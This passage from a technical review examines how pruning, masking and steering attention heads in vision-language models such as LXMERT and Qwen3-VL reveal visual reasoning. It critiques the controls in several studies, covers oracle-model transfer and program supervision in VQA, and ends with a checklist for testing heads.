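Pruning the V←L heads lowered accuracy by 23.4 points, a net loss of about a quarter of the questions that the model had answered correctly. Kervadec and colleagues nevertheless describe both the V and V←L heads as "hardly impacted" by pruning, which is true only of the V (vision) heads. Swapped column labels could not explain the discrepancy, because accuracy fell even more in the other cross-modal column.

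They conclude that most of the reasoning happens in the language stream, with visual information coming in through the vl heads. The table supports the claim about the vl heads, though the architecture already makes them the only way for objects to reach the answer. The table also shows that the oracle model often needs the words to select objects through the lv heads before the vl heads carry those objects back to the words.

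The result is also a useful check on the k-number. Kervadec and colleagues had found that most vision and lv heads in the oracle model attend almost uniformly, so replacing their attention maps with uniform ones should make little difference. This was true for the vision heads, where the effect was negligible, but not for the lv heads. A few peaked rows or a few peaked heads may have been important without changing the typical k-number much.

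Even with all 20 vl heads pruned, the model still has some information about the image, because each word receives an average of the objects. The oracle model's input encodes each object's class, so the average could still indicate, for example, that there is a banana somewhere in the picture. This may be why accuracy stayed at 52.8%, above the 41.1% that Tan and Bansal list for a baseline without an image, although the two figures come from different models and different sets of questions.

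Pruning the language heads brought accuracy below even that baseline, probably because the model had lost information about the question as well as the picture. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) similarly reports that newer models were more sensitive to changes in heads that attend mainly to text than to changes in other heads. A large fall in accuracy therefore need not mean that the heads carried visual evidence.

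Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether a pruned model falls back on common answers. Kervadec and colleagues would have had to report accuracy on rare and frequent answers separately to show that. If pruning the vl heads makes the model rely on training statistics, accuracy should fall sharply on red and green bananas but change little on yellow ones.

### How pruning affects different kinds of question

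Kervadec and colleagues also pruned random selections of the 80 heads in the cross-modal layers, from none of them to all of them, and plotted accuracy for each group of question functions. In the oracle model, the curves had different shapes:

- For "filter" questions, which narrow down objects by a property, and "choose" questions, which offer alternatives, accuracy fell only after they had pruned a large number of heads.
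- For "verify" questions, which check a claim, and "and" questions, which check two, accuracy fell early and steeply.
- Questions about what two objects have in common also suffered badly. Kervadec and colleagues later found that the ll heads were essential for these.

In the noisy model, the effect of pruning seemed unrelated to the question function. Kervadec and colleagues take the oracle's curves as evidence that the oracle is modular, meaning it has learned to handle different functions with differently distributed groups of heads.

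Part of the pattern could have a simpler cause. Suppose pruning lowers the model's success at checking one fact from 95% to 80%. If an "and" question requires two such checks to succeed, its success rate falls from 90% to 64%. The question loses 26 points while a single check loses 15, even if the same heads do all the checking. This would not explain why "verify" questions also fall early, so the modular reading may still be right. But random pruning shows only how many heads a function can lose. To show that particular heads serve a function, researchers have to disable those heads and find that other functions still work. Jiang and colleagues tested for this by masking the heads for one function and running the model on another.

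### "Is the person wearing shorts?"

VisQA lets a user prune selected heads and ask the question again within seconds. The experts had found the right links for this question in the first lv layer, and one thought the model might exploit dataset biases without those links.

Jaunet and colleagues tested this by pruning all four lv heads in that layer. The oracle-trained transfer model had correctly answered "yes", a rare answer to this question. After pruning, it answered "no", the most frequent one. The vl heads in later layers also attended less selectively, and attention in some of them became nearly uniform.

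The expert made the prediction before the test, which makes the result more convincing than an explanation made up afterwards. The change in the later vl heads also makes sense, since an lv head can affect the answer only through them.

But the switch to the frequent answer adds little to the evidence. On a yes/no question, any damage large enough to change "yes" will almost certainly produce "no". Pruning four other heads might have had the same effect. The experiment would have been much stronger if Jaunet and colleagues had also pruned other groups of four heads and asked a similar question for which "yes" is the frequent answer and "no" the correct one. If the model then switched from "no" to "yes", a general drift towards "no" could not explain the change.

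The case also depended on the correct answer being rare. Had the person worn trousers, the model could have answered "no" through reasoning before the pruning and through bias after it, with no change visible to the user. For such questions it is better to check the model's probabilities, which VisQA displays for the five highest-ranked answers. If the probability of "no" drops from 95% to 67%, the pruned heads contributed to the prediction even though the answer is the same.

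When Jaunet and colleagues pruned the heads that linked words to the "television" and "knob" boxes in the hair dryer example, the model answered "cell phone", a more common answer in the dataset. This supports their suspicion that these heads had pulled the model towards "remote-control". It also shows how a head can use the picture and still contribute to a wrong answer.

### "Are there both knives and pizzas in this image?"

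In another case, pruning made the model more accurate. The picture contains no knife, and the detector had not reported one, but the transfer model answered "yes", the most frequent answer. It correctly answered "no" when Jaunet and colleagues asked only about knives, and again when they swapped the two nouns in the original question. They concluded that the model ignores the first noun in questions with "and", which would explain all three answers.

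The heads that relate words to words gave little or no attention to "and", but 19 of them focused on "both". These 19 were spread across most of the language layers and some of the ll heads. When Jaunet and colleagues pruned these 19, the model answered "no" whichever noun came first.

They then tried the same pruning on all 34 questions in their evaluation set that contain "and".

| Order of the nouns | Accuracy before pruning (%) | Accuracy after pruning (%) | Approximate gain in correct answers |
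|---|---|---|---|
| As in the dataset | 62 | 76 | 5 (from 21 to 26) |
| Swapped | 64 | 74 | 3 (from 22 to 25) |

A gain of 14 percentage points on 34 questions is about five more correct answers, which could be due to chance. Jaunet and colleagues do not report how many answers the pruning corrected and how many it spoiled, and the probability depends on both. Suppose each changed answer were equally likely to improve or get worse. If the pruning changed five answers, all five would go the same way about 6% of the time. If it corrected eight and spoiled three, a split at least that uneven would happen about 23% of the time.

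They found the 19 heads by studying the question about knives and pizzas, which may be one of the 34. A fair test would use questions with "and" that played no part in choosing the heads, including some about pictures that contain both objects. If pruning simply makes the model answer "no" more often, it will raise accuracy where "no" is correct and lower it elsewhere.

The other missing control is a comparison with matched random heads. Jaunet and colleagues pruned 19 of the VL-Transformer's 56 heads that relate words to words. They could have also pruned many random sets of 19 other heads, each with the same number from each layer as the original set. Early and late layers do different work, so without this matching, an effect of the layer could be mistaken for an effect of the heads chosen. If most of the random sets also raised accuracy by five questions, the attention to "both" would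 not explain the improvement.

Small gains after disabling heads do occur without an obvious reason. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) ablated the heads that contributed most to a model's use of images. A second vision-language model judged the results:

| Heads ablated | Captions judged accurate (%) | Answers judged accurate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 | 68 |
| 5 | 81 | 72 |
| 10 | 78 | 72 |

With 20 heads ablated, only 66% of captions were accurate, and with 50 ablated, the captions relied heavily on generic language. The same heads seemed useful for captions but slightly harmful for answers. A rise of four points may be noise, or the judge may have been inconsistent, so an improvement after ablation is not enough to show that the heads had been causing errors.

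### Twelve ways to find "visual heads"

Park and colleagues compared their visual retrieval heads with only one random set of heads, and Gandikota and Bau did the same for their gaze heads. One study masked its heads, while the other steered them. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) masked and steered the same heads and compared them with many random sets.

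They worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-8B and ranked its heads by attention mass on a target picture in a strip of six. This score requires three choices:

- The query can be ordinal ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or referring ("Find the truck.").
- The attention source, meaning the rows of the map that go into the average, can be the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the query, or the tokens of the model's answer.
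- The strips can consist of comic panels or of photographs.

All combinations give 12 settings, including those of the two earlier studies. For each setting, Kadir and Sonntag took the 100 highest-scoring heads and counted how many stayed in the top 100 when they changed one choice.

| What they changed | Heads kept out of 100 (median) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but using a different half of the data | not given | 96 to 99 |
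| Comics or photographs | 84 | 78 to 91 |
| Type of query | 55 | 35 to 79 |
| Attention source | 49 | 36 to 79 |

Two random sets of 100 from the model's 1,152 heads would share about nine, so the settings overlap more than chance would predict. But using the last token's row instead of the query's rows typically changes half the set. When only the top 20 heads were selected, the original gaze-head setting and the retrieval-head score computed from the query's rows shared two.

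### Does the model need these heads?

Kadir and Sonntag tested necessity with multiple-choice questions about photographs. They asked "Which of the following is shown in this image?" with four options, and masked the selected heads' attention to the whole image. They then did the same with an unrelated photograph that matched none of the options. The necessity score is the difference between the two falls in the probability $P$ of the originally correct letter:

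$$\text{necessity}=\big(P_{\text{matched}}-P_{\text{matched, masked}}\big)-\big(P_{\text{unrelated}}-P_{\text{unrelated, masked}}\big)$$

Masking the heads chosen with referring queries, query tokens and photographs lowered the probability from 0.995 to 0.883 on matched images and raised it from 0.217 to 0.230 on unrelated images. The score is the drop on matched images minus the drop on unrelated images, or 0.112 − (−0.013) = 0.125.

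To place such a score, they drew random sets with the same number of heads per layer. If $b$ of $R$ random sets score at least as high as the selected heads, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

With 20 random sets, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, which would not be significant after correcting for the 12 settings tested. Kadir and Sonntag therefore drew 250 random sets for the two most promising settings, which combined referring queries with query tokens. The heads from these settings scored higher than all 250 random sets, at 17.5 (comics) and 19.2 (photographs) standard deviations above the average random set. After correction, p was 0.048 for both.

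The number of standard deviations is so high partly because the random sets' scores hardly varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.007. In absolute terms the effect is moderate, since the model still gave the correct letter a probability of 0.883 when 100 of its best-placed heads could not attend to the image.

The table gives the scores for all 12 settings. For steering, the average of 20 random sets follows in brackets.

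| Query | Attention source | Necessity, comics | Necessity, photographs | Steering, comics | Steering, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | last token | −0.009 | −0.002 | −0.003 (−0.039) | 0.159 (0.092) |
| Ordinal | query tokens | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.139 (0.061) | 0.169 (−0.056) |
| Ordinal | answer tokens | 0.017 | 0.038 | 0.033 (−0.079) | 0.073 (0.025) |
| Referring | last token | 0.002 | −0.002 | −0.303 (0.303) | −0.132 (0.257) |
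| Referring | query tokens | 0.116 | 0.126 | 0.173 (−0.086) | 0.148 (0.147) |
| Referring | answer tokens | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.078 (0.173) | 0.102 (0.084) |

Whether the model needed the selected heads depended on which tokens' attention was used to find them. All four sets found through the query tokens beat their 20 random sets, while none of the four found through the last token did. The gaze-head setting (ordinal query, last token) scored about zero on both kinds of strip. Masking the heads only at the last token also had no effect, while masking them only at the question and options had the full effect. For this task, image information evidently reached the answer through the text. This agrees with what Salazar and colleagues found when they listed the permitted answers in the prompt.

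The score has a weakness, because results on the unrelated photograph cannot reveal general damage. The model is already close to guessing there, so a damaged model does about as well as an intact one. Kadir and Sonntag acknowledge this, and as further checks they masked the image attention of heads that attend mostly to text, attention-sink heads, three whole layers, and 200 or 400 random heads. None of these scored above 0.025. The 100 heads that attend most to the image scored −0.002, which fits what Kim and colleagues found about image attention.

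They also built grids of four photographs and hid either the relevant photograph or another one from the selected heads. Both conditions hide an equal area, so general damage should cancel out. Heads found through query or answer tokens accounted for 25% to 53% of the effect of greying out the relevant photograph itself, while heads found through the last token accounted for at most 1%. This is the most convincing of their necessity tests, though it covers only 120 grids.

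The effect was smaller in other models. The same kind of heads scored 0.054 in Qwen3-VL-4B and 0.029 in Qwen2-VL-7B, both above all 20 random sets. On eight other benchmarks and five further models, heads found through query or answer tokens always scored higher than a random set, but Kadir and Sonntag drew only one random set per comparison. Heads found through the last token mostly scored close to zero there too, except in Qwen3.5-9B, where they scored 0.223.

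### Can these heads redirect the answer?

To measure steering, Kadir and Sonntag used grids of four photographs, each matching one answer option. They forced the selected heads to attend to one photograph by adding a number $\beta$ to the attention scores of its image tokens and subtracting $\beta$ from those of the other three. The steering score is the probability of the correct option when the heads attend to the correct photograph, minus its probability when they attend to a wrong one.

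Suppose the correct option is "banana". Steering the selected heads to the banana gives that option a probability of 0.70, and steering them to a photograph of a train gives it 0.45. The score is the difference, 0.25, which is good evidence that these particular heads control the answer only if random heads score lower. If 100 random heads give 0.72 and 0.44, their score is 0.28, so the selected heads affect the answer no more than random ones do.

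None of the 12 sets steered significantly better than random sets from the same layers. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with only one of them could make almost any set look good or bad. Kadir and Sonntag could not explain the spread. Random sets from exactly the same layers differed by up to 1.1, and how much their heads normally attended to the image predicted almost none of the difference.

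The strength of the steering may be part of the problem. Following the published code for gaze heads, they set $\beta$ to 10,000. This makes a steered head give practically all its attention to one photograph and none to the text, at every position from which it can attend to the image. With $\beta=3$, the odds of attending to a token in the chosen photograph rise by a factor of about 20 relative to text and about 400 relative to the other photographs, so the head's attention can still depend on the question.

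In a small pilot with $\beta=3$, the heads found through referring queries and query tokens scored 0.869 (comics) and 0.789 (photographs), while random sets averaged −0.103 and 0.204. Gaze heads found on comics also scored higher than their random sets (0.308 versus −0.134), but those found on photographs did not. The pilot used only five random sets per setting, so p could not fall below 1/6. Still, it is a good reason not to rule out that steering can identify special heads.

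The results also weaken Gandikota and Bau's case for gaze heads but do not overturn it. Their 83.1% redirection rate came from free-text answers about comic strips, and a language model had to assign every answer to a panel. Kadir and Sonntag used different pictures and measured the probabilities of four letters. On 11 pointing tasks in Qwen3-VL-8B, 20 gaze heads scored 0.139 and one random set of heads scored 0.102, or 73% as much. However, gaze heads had a steering score above zero in seven of eight other models, and the single random set never scored above 0.003 in any of the eight. The small gap between gaze heads and random heads may therefore be partly specific to Qwen3-VL-8B.

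Even when random heads are matched by layer, the selected heads could matter only because they attend more to the image. Kadir and Sonntag therefore drew a second group of random sets from heads with similar image attention, and all the necessity effects remained. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) used a similar control to study how models compare two images. It matched heads by how much attention passed from one image to the other, then trained either the selected heads or the controls. In three of four comparisons, the attention-matched heads did about as well as random ones. In the fourth, in Qwen3-VL-8B, they closed about 40% of the gap between random and selected heads, so the amount of attention explained some of the selected heads' advantage there.

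In Kadir and Sonntag's main tests, the model names what is in a photograph by choosing from four options. The photographs do not conflict with a strong expectation, as one of a green banana would. The heads the model needs to recognise a banana may not be the ones that stop it from answering "yellow" when asked the colour of a green one.

### A checklist for testing heads

- State exactly what the intervention does, which tokens it affects and at which rows. "We pruned the head" is not enough.
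- Choose the heads on one set of questions and test them on another. For a claim about "both", that means new questions and new pictures.
- Write down the expected change beforehand, including cases where the answer should stay the same.
- Make sure that the questions require the image. On one of Kadir and Sonntag's converted tasks, the model scored 85.0% with a grey image and 82.5% with the real one. In another benchmark, "1" was the correct answer to about 80% of the questions. Masking visual heads on such questions reveals very little.
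- Report rare and frequent answers separately, and give the change in probability as well as the number of changed answers.
- Compare the heads with at least 100 random sets that have the same number of heads in each layer. If the claim concerns where the heads attend, match the random heads by their amount of attention too.
- Look for general damage by testing the model on questions that it can answer from text alone.
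- Repeat the test with different numbers of heads. In Kadir and Sonntag's experiments, the necessity score was between 0.015 and 0.045 for 20 to 60 heads, and between 0.09 and 0.20 for 100 to 160. Someone who had tried only 20 heads could have dismissed the effect.
- When steering, try several strengths, starting with one that leaves the heads some attention for the question.

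## Comparing a model's heads with those of a model given perfect object labels

Suppose a vl head spreads the attention of the word "banana" over twenty objects. This could be a fault, or the same head might do so in a model that answers nearly every question correctly. To find out, a user needs to compare the head with those of a model that reasons. Nobody can certify that a model reasons, so Kervadec and colleagues used the best substitute they could train, a model given perfect object labels and therefore unaffected by a detector's mistakes.

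### The oracle model

The oracle has the same architecture as the noisy model. It receives every object that people annotated in the image, including those the question doesn't concern, instead of 36 detected objects. Each object's class is given as a symbol, such as "banana", in place of an appearance vector.

Kervadec and colleagues describe this input as classes and bounding boxes in their analysis of the heads, but as classes and attributes in their training procedure. The difference matters for the banana, because an oracle without attributes would not be given its colour. The oracle probably did receive attributes, since it answers 91.5% of GQA's validation questions correctly and the validation set includes questions about colour.

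Jaunet and colleagues report that the oracle is about 80% accurate on questions with rare answers, compared with about 20% for the noisy model. The 20% figure probably covers only the very rarest answers, since the noisy model scores between 43% and 48% on rare answers as GQA-OOD defines them. Kervadec and colleagues treat the oracle's steadier accuracy as evidence, but not proof, that it is closer to reasoning.

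### Why poor vision could teach shortcuts

Kervadec and colleagues blame the detector for much of the noisy model's bias. If the detector misses or misclassifies the banana, even a perfect reasoner can only guess its colour, and the best guess is the usual answer. The model can then easily reduce its errors during training by relying on statistics.

For example, 70 of the 100 bananas in the section on dataset bias are yellow. Suppose the detected objects reveal a banana's colour in only 60% of cases, whatever the colour is.

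| Strategy | Accuracy with perfect objects (%) | Accuracy with unreliable objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "yellow" | 70 | 70 |
| Use the banana's colour, and answer "yellow" if it is unreadable | 100 | 88 |

Learning to use the banana's colour gains a model 30 points when its object labels are perfect, but only 18 when they are unreliable. Training with unreliable labels therefore rewards the model less for learning to use the image.

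The example also shows that the oracle's lead over a model doesn't reveal why the model does badly on rare answers. The second strategy makes the best possible use of unreliable objects, yet it gets 100% of the yellow bananas right and only 60% of the others. A model can therefore do badly on rare answers because it never learned to use the image, or because it used the image but couldn't get usable information from it.

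### Attention shapes that depend on the question

The oracle's vl heads vary more in shape than the noisy model's. In their poster, *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in Visual Question Answering?*, Kervadec and colleagues describe the noisy model's heads as mostly uniform.

To find out what makes a bimorph head switch between peaked and uniform attention, they grouped the validation questions by 54 functions from GQA's annotations. The functions overlap a little. For example, "filter" includes "filter color" and "filter size". For each head and function, they took the median k-number.

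In the oracle model, attention was peaked for most "choose" functions. It was nearly uniform for "choose location" and "verify weather", perhaps because the model needs the whole scene to answer such questions. Attention in the language and vl heads depended strongly on the function, unlike in most vision and lv heads.

The clearest example is "choose color", the function used for questions such as "Is the banana yellow or green?" Across all questions, the four vl heads in the oracle's third cross-modal layer are bimorph. On "choose color" questions, the first, second and fourth become peaked and the third becomes uniform. In the noisy model, the vl heads keep the same shapes for "choose color" as for other questions.

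Kervadec and colleagues then compared the models across all heads in the cross-modal layers. For each question $x$, they took the median k-number over the rows of each of the 80 heads and put the results in a list:

$$p(x)=\big(\tilde k_1(x),\ \tilde k_2(x),\ \dots,\ \tilde k_{80}(x)\big)$$

They plotted these profiles in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar profiles close together. The oracle's profiles clustered by type of function, while the noisy model's were much more mixed together.

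GQA generates its questions from templates, so a question's function is closely tied to its wording. The oracle's heads may be responding to words like "or" instead of carrying out different operations. Wording alone can't explain the clusters, because the noisy model receives the same questions and its profiles hardly cluster. But the clusters show only that the oracle's attention changes with the kind of question, and this doesn't establish that it answers by reasoning.

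The profile uses the median over rows, so a vl head that is peaked only for "banana" appears uniform. The accuracy of a classifier trained to predict the function from the 80 numbers would measure how well the functions separate, which a t-SNE plot does not do. This accuracy could be compared between the two models.

### Finding the same head in two models

If the oracle's second head in some layer links "fork" to the fork, a user can't simply open the second head in the noisy model. A layer combines its heads by multiplying each one's output by its own block of a learned matrix and adding the results:

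$$\mathrm{output}=\sum_{h=1}^{4} t^{(h)}(x)\,W^{O}_{h}$$

Here $t^{(h)}(x)$ is the output of head $h$ and $W^{O}_{h}$ is its block of the matrix. Swapping two heads along with their blocks leaves the sum unchanged, so training does not determine which position learns which role. All 24 orderings of four heads compute the same function.

Searching every head in the layer, as Jaunet and colleagues did for the knife, accounts for the fact that heads may be in a different order in each model. But training could also have placed the same function in another layer or divided it among several heads. The search should cover the same number of heads in every model, since the best of four heads will usually look better than a single head chosen in advance.

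Kervadec and colleagues compared the second layer of vl heads in three models, using a question about whether a fork is to the left or right of the bowl that holds the sauce. In the oracle, which is given perfect object labels, a head directed attention to the fork. The transfer model, which starts from the oracle's weights but receives detected objects, did the same to a lesser extent. The noisy model did not, even after they allowed for reordering.

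The detector had labelled the fork as a knife. As with the missed knife, the transformer never receives the label, so the noisy model must have had trouble matching the word "fork" to the object's appearance vector. The transfer model made this match with the same kind of input. Kervadec and colleagues found similar patterns in several heads of that layer. They also found a second example in the first layer, where the oracle and the transfer model attended to a bench and the noisy model did not.

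Besides finding the fork, the model must find the sauce, identify the bowl that contains it, and compare the positions of the bowl and the fork. The head's usual role is of little help here, because Kervadec and colleagues describe it as responding to questions that verify an attribute or colour, and this question is about position.

### Transferring the oracle's weights

The oracle is useless for a new photograph unless somebody first annotates every object. Kervadec and colleagues therefore tried to carry over what it had learned to a model that works with a detector:

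1. Train the oracle on annotated objects from GQA.
2. Copy its weights into a new model that receives detected objects. The layers that relate objects to objects before the two streams meet start from random weights, because symbols and appearance vectors are too different.
3. Optionally, continue with general pre-training on images and sentences, as for LXMERT.
4. Train the model to answer questions from GQA or VQA2.

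Wolf (2021), one of the co-authors, names two changes the model must handle in the new input in the talk *Visualizing, evaluating and transferring reasoning patterns in VQA*. In a "presence shift", objects are missing or appear more than once. In an "appearance shift", objects of the same class, such as two bananas, no longer have the same vector.

| Training | Rare answers (%) | Frequent answers (%) | GQA (%) | VQA2 (%) |
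|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy model | 42.9 | 49.5 | 52.4 | not given |
| Transfer | 48.5 | 55.5 | 56.8 | not given |
| Noisy model with pre-training | 47.5 | 54.7 | 56.8 | 69.7 |
| Transfer with pre-training | 48.3 | 55.2 | 57.8 | 70.2 |

Without pre-training, transfer raised accuracy by 5.6 points on rare answers and by 4.4 points on GQA as a whole. With pre-training, the gains were 0.8 and 1.0 points. GQA-OOD has just over a thousand test questions with rare answers, so a gain of 0.8 points is eight or nine more correct answers.

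Without pre-training, transfer from the oracle raised accuracy by 6.0 points on questions with frequent answers and by slightly less on those with rare answers. The relative gap between the two narrowed only from 15.4% to 14.4%. These figures don't support Kervadec and colleagues' conclusion that the gain is especially high on rare answers and that the oracle therefore passed on reasoning rather than bias.

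They also write that pre-training alone does not improve accuracy on rare answers, although it raised accuracy from 42.9% to 47.5%. It did not improve the transfer model, which went from 48.5% to 48.3%. Jaunet and colleagues claim that the small transfer model beats the full LXMERT on rare answers, but in Kervadec and colleagues' figures LXMERT is ahead, with 49.8% against 48.3%.

A further experiment shows which part of the procedure matters. The accuracies are for GQA's validation questions.

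| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Noisy model | 61.7 |
| Oracle's weights used directly on the detector's predicted classes | 58.8 |
| Oracle's weights, with only the visual layers retrained | 61.7 |
| Oracle's weights, with the whole model retrained | 66.3 |

The second row helps to explain the oracle's lead. The oracle scores 91.5% with annotated objects, but the same weights do slightly worse than the noisy model when given the detector's classes. Losing the attributes may explain some of this drop. Even after full retraining, the transfer model closes only 4.6 points of the 29.8-point gap between the noisy model and the oracle. So most of the oracle's advantage seems to depend on having clean objects when it answers, though retraining may also have erased some of what the oracle had learned.

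The transfer model kept some of the oracle's attention shapes. The four vl heads from the "choose color" example were still bimorph and still changed with the function, but less clearly than in the oracle. This is better evidence than the original comparison because the transfer and noisy models both receive detected objects, so the difference between their heads must come from training. However, the heads may have kept their shapes only because they started with them, so checking whether they contribute to the gain would require pruning them in the transfer model.

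### Supervising the steps of reasoning

Later in 2021, Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues tried to reduce what the model loses during transfer, in *Supervising the Transfer of Reasoning Patterns in VQA*. GQA supplies a program for each question, which lists the operations that lead to the answer. For a question about whether the boat to the left of a flag looks small or large, the operations are "select", "relate" and "choose size".

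They attached a small network, the program decoder, to the final CLS vector. It first predicts the sequence of operations. It then predicts what each operation works on, which can be words in the question, objects in the image or the results of other operations. Training adds the errors in these predictions to the ordinary error in the answer:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{answer}}+\alpha\mathcal L_{\text{operations}}+\beta\mathcal L_{\text{dependencies}}+\gamma\mathcal L_{\text{words}}+\delta\mathcal L_{\text{objects}}$$

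The first three weights are 1 and $\delta$ is 100. Since GQA's programs refer to annotated objects, Kervadec and colleagues matched these to detected objects by how much their boxes overlap. The model doesn't execute the predicted program. It still takes its answer from CLS, and the extra task only encourages CLS and the other vectors to carry information about the program's steps.

Program supervision raised accuracy when added to transfer without pre-training, from 48.2% to 48.8% on rare answers, from 54.6% to 56.1% on frequent ones, and from 57.0% to 57.8% on GQA. With pre-training, it raised accuracy from 47.1% to 48.0% on rare answers, from 54.8% to 56.6% on frequent ones, and from 58.4% to 59.3% on GQA. In both cases, accuracy rose more on frequent answers than on rare ones.

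The same experiments did not show the earlier gain from adding transfer to pre-training. A pre-trained model without transfer scored 47.5% on rare answers and 58.5% on GQA, slightly better than the 47.1% and 58.4% with transfer. The results may differ from the earlier ones because Kervadec and colleagues now pre-trained only on GQA's larger, unbalanced training set. The benefit of transfer for a pre-trained model is small and depends on the set-up.

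To see which predictions help, they added them one after another. All the models below lack pre-training.

| Training | Rare answers, validation (%) | GQA validation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 46.9 | 62.2 |
| Operations added | 46.5 | 62.5 |
| Dependencies added | 46.8 | 62.8 |
| Question words added | 47.3 | 63.7 |
| Image objects added | 49.9 | 66.2 |
| Programs taken from other questions | 45.7 | 61.4 |
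| Transfer, no programs | 50.0 | 66.4 |
| Transfer and programs | 50.4 | 67.4 |

Learning the sequence of operations barely helped. The largest gain came from learning which objects each operation concerns, which brought the model almost exactly to the level that transfer reaches without any programs. Combining the two methods added only 0.4 to 1.0 points. They may therefore teach much the same skill, matching words to detected objects. Most visual reasoning requires that skill, but it is more basic than the "reasoning patterns" in the titles of both papers.

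When Kervadec and colleagues predicted programs from the word and object vectors before the cross-modal layers, accuracy on GQA's validation questions was 66.5%, no better than with transfer alone. Program supervision helped only when applied after those layers, which again suggests that it improves the connection between words and objects.

Their theoretical argument concerns sample complexity, the number of training examples a model needs to reach a given accuracy. They assume that a question selects one of several forms of reasoning, and that program supervision lets the model learn the selection and each form separately. For a two-layer network, their upper bound for learning everything together is then larger by a factor of about

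$$C=\sqrt2\,\frac{\Gamma\!\left(\frac m2+\frac12\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac m2\right)}\approx\sqrt m$$

where $m$ is the length of the question's vector and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. With $m=128$, the width of their own model, $C$ is about 11. The argument makes the benefit plausible, but a larger upper bound doesn't prove that a model needs more examples, and their transformer is far more complicated than a two-layer network.

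### Are the gains due to grounding?

A model's answer is grounded if it depends on the relevant part of the image. The earlier result about random regions suggests that training a model for grounding can raise its accuracy for reasons other than better grounding. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) obtained that result in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, using two grounding methods, HINT and SCR. Both methods measure a model's reliance on a region by how sensitive the answer's probability is to small changes in the region's vector.

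Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with wrong regions. "Irrelevant" regions reverse the human scores, so that the least relevant region scores highest.

| Regions used in training | HINT, VQA-CP (%) | SCR, VQA-CP (%) | HINT, VQA2 (%) | SCR, VQA2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
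| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, new in every round | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

On VQA-CP, wrong regions worked as well as relevant ones. On VQA2, where the common answers are the same in training and testing, every variant did worse than the original model. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra training only disrupts what the model has learned about common answers. They got 48.9% on VQA-CP without using any regions, by also training the model to give every possible answer a score of zero on 1% of the data.

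When HINT was trained on relevant regions and answered correctly, the region that most affected its answer was outside the three most relevant ones in 70% of cases. With SCR, the figure was 80%.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) partially defends these methods. The detected objects often lack the information needed to answer a question, so a method may train the model to rely on a region whose vector doesn't contain the answer. Reich and Schultz found that grounding methods can be much more effective once the evaluation corrects for this. Their argument fits Kervadec and colleagues' view that poor vision hinders learning.

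The transfer results don't follow the pattern that Shrestha and colleagues found. Accuracy on frequent answers rose by 6.0 points without pre-training, whereas it should have fallen if transfer only made the model forget common answers. Program supervision also passes a test modelled on theirs, since training on programs from other questions lowered accuracy. A stricter test would keep the correct operations and question words and randomise only the objects, because the objects produced most of the gain.

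Neither paper reports the equivalent test for the oracle, which would train it on annotated objects from the wrong images and then transfer its weights. If that helped as much as training on objects from the right images, the gain would come from extra training on GQA's questions and not from perfect vision.

Even if a test of transfer succeeded, the oracle would still be a flawed reference because its task is easier than the noisy model's. GQA's questions are generated from the same kind of annotations that the oracle receives. When the input includes attributes, the oracle can answer "What is the color of the banana?" by finding the banana's entry and copying its colour. All bananas also share one class symbol, so a head can match the word to the object much more easily than if each banana had a different vector. This alone could make the oracle's attention more peaked.

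A fairer comparison would separate the effect of clean input from the ability to reason. One could remove or mislabel annotated objects at several error rates, including the detector's, retrain the oracle at each rate, and see when its heads stop responding to the question's function. One could also compare the oracle and the noisy model only on questions for which the detector found every necessary object. If the noisy model's heads were still uniform on those questions, missing objects could not be the reason.

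### Text as a reference for decoder models

A decoder model offers a simpler comparison, because it can receive the same scene as an image or as a written description. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison in Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. In one of its five tasks, the model counts the bananas either in a picture or in a list of words such as "car flower banana". The written version serves as the oracle's perfect labels, and the model needs no retraining. Both versions go through the same model, so heads don't have to be matched between models.

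For each task and form of input, they looked for a circuit, a small set of components that preserves most of the model's performance. A component is an attention head or a single neuron at a particular position in the input. They ranked components by their estimated effect on the answer and added them until the circuit reached over 80% of the full model's performance. When measuring the circuit's performance, they gave all other components their values from a run with a different answer.

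They then measured how much the circuits for images and text overlap by dividing the number of shared components by the number that appear in either circuit. After correcting for chance, the overlap was close to zero where the model processes the image or description, 12% at the question's tokens and 38% at the final token. Ignoring this correction, two circuits of 100 components each with an overlap of 12% would share about 21 components.

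Nikankin and colleagues next swapped parts of the circuits for images and text. Swapping the components at the question's tokens or at the final token barely changed performance, so the two circuits' components there did much the same job, though few were shared. Swapping the components that process the image or description reduced performance substantially.

This makes unfamiliar head patterns weaker evidence of bias exploitation. If one model can do the same job with different components depending on the form of the input, two separately trained models surely can too. The noisy model's heads may look unlike the oracle's and still carry out the same step. A swap like this one would test for that, but it is harder between the oracle and the noisy model because their internal vectors may not encode information in the same way.

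Nikankin and colleagues also found that the vectors of image tokens come to resemble those of the matching text only in later layers, too late to have much effect on the tokens that follow. When they copied these vectors from later layers back into earlier ones, the accuracy gap between images and text shrank by a third on average. This supports the idea that vision is a bottleneck in decoder models too, although the study aimed to explain that gap, not to detect bias exploitation.

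The comparison depends on changing only the form of the input. *Visual Text Compression as Measure Transport* (2026) does this by giving a model written passages either as text or as a picture of the text, with the same question and answer format. The difference in score then estimates how much performance the model loses by reading through the visual encoder. The paper measures only the model's answers, not its heads, but the same control is useful for questions about photographs.

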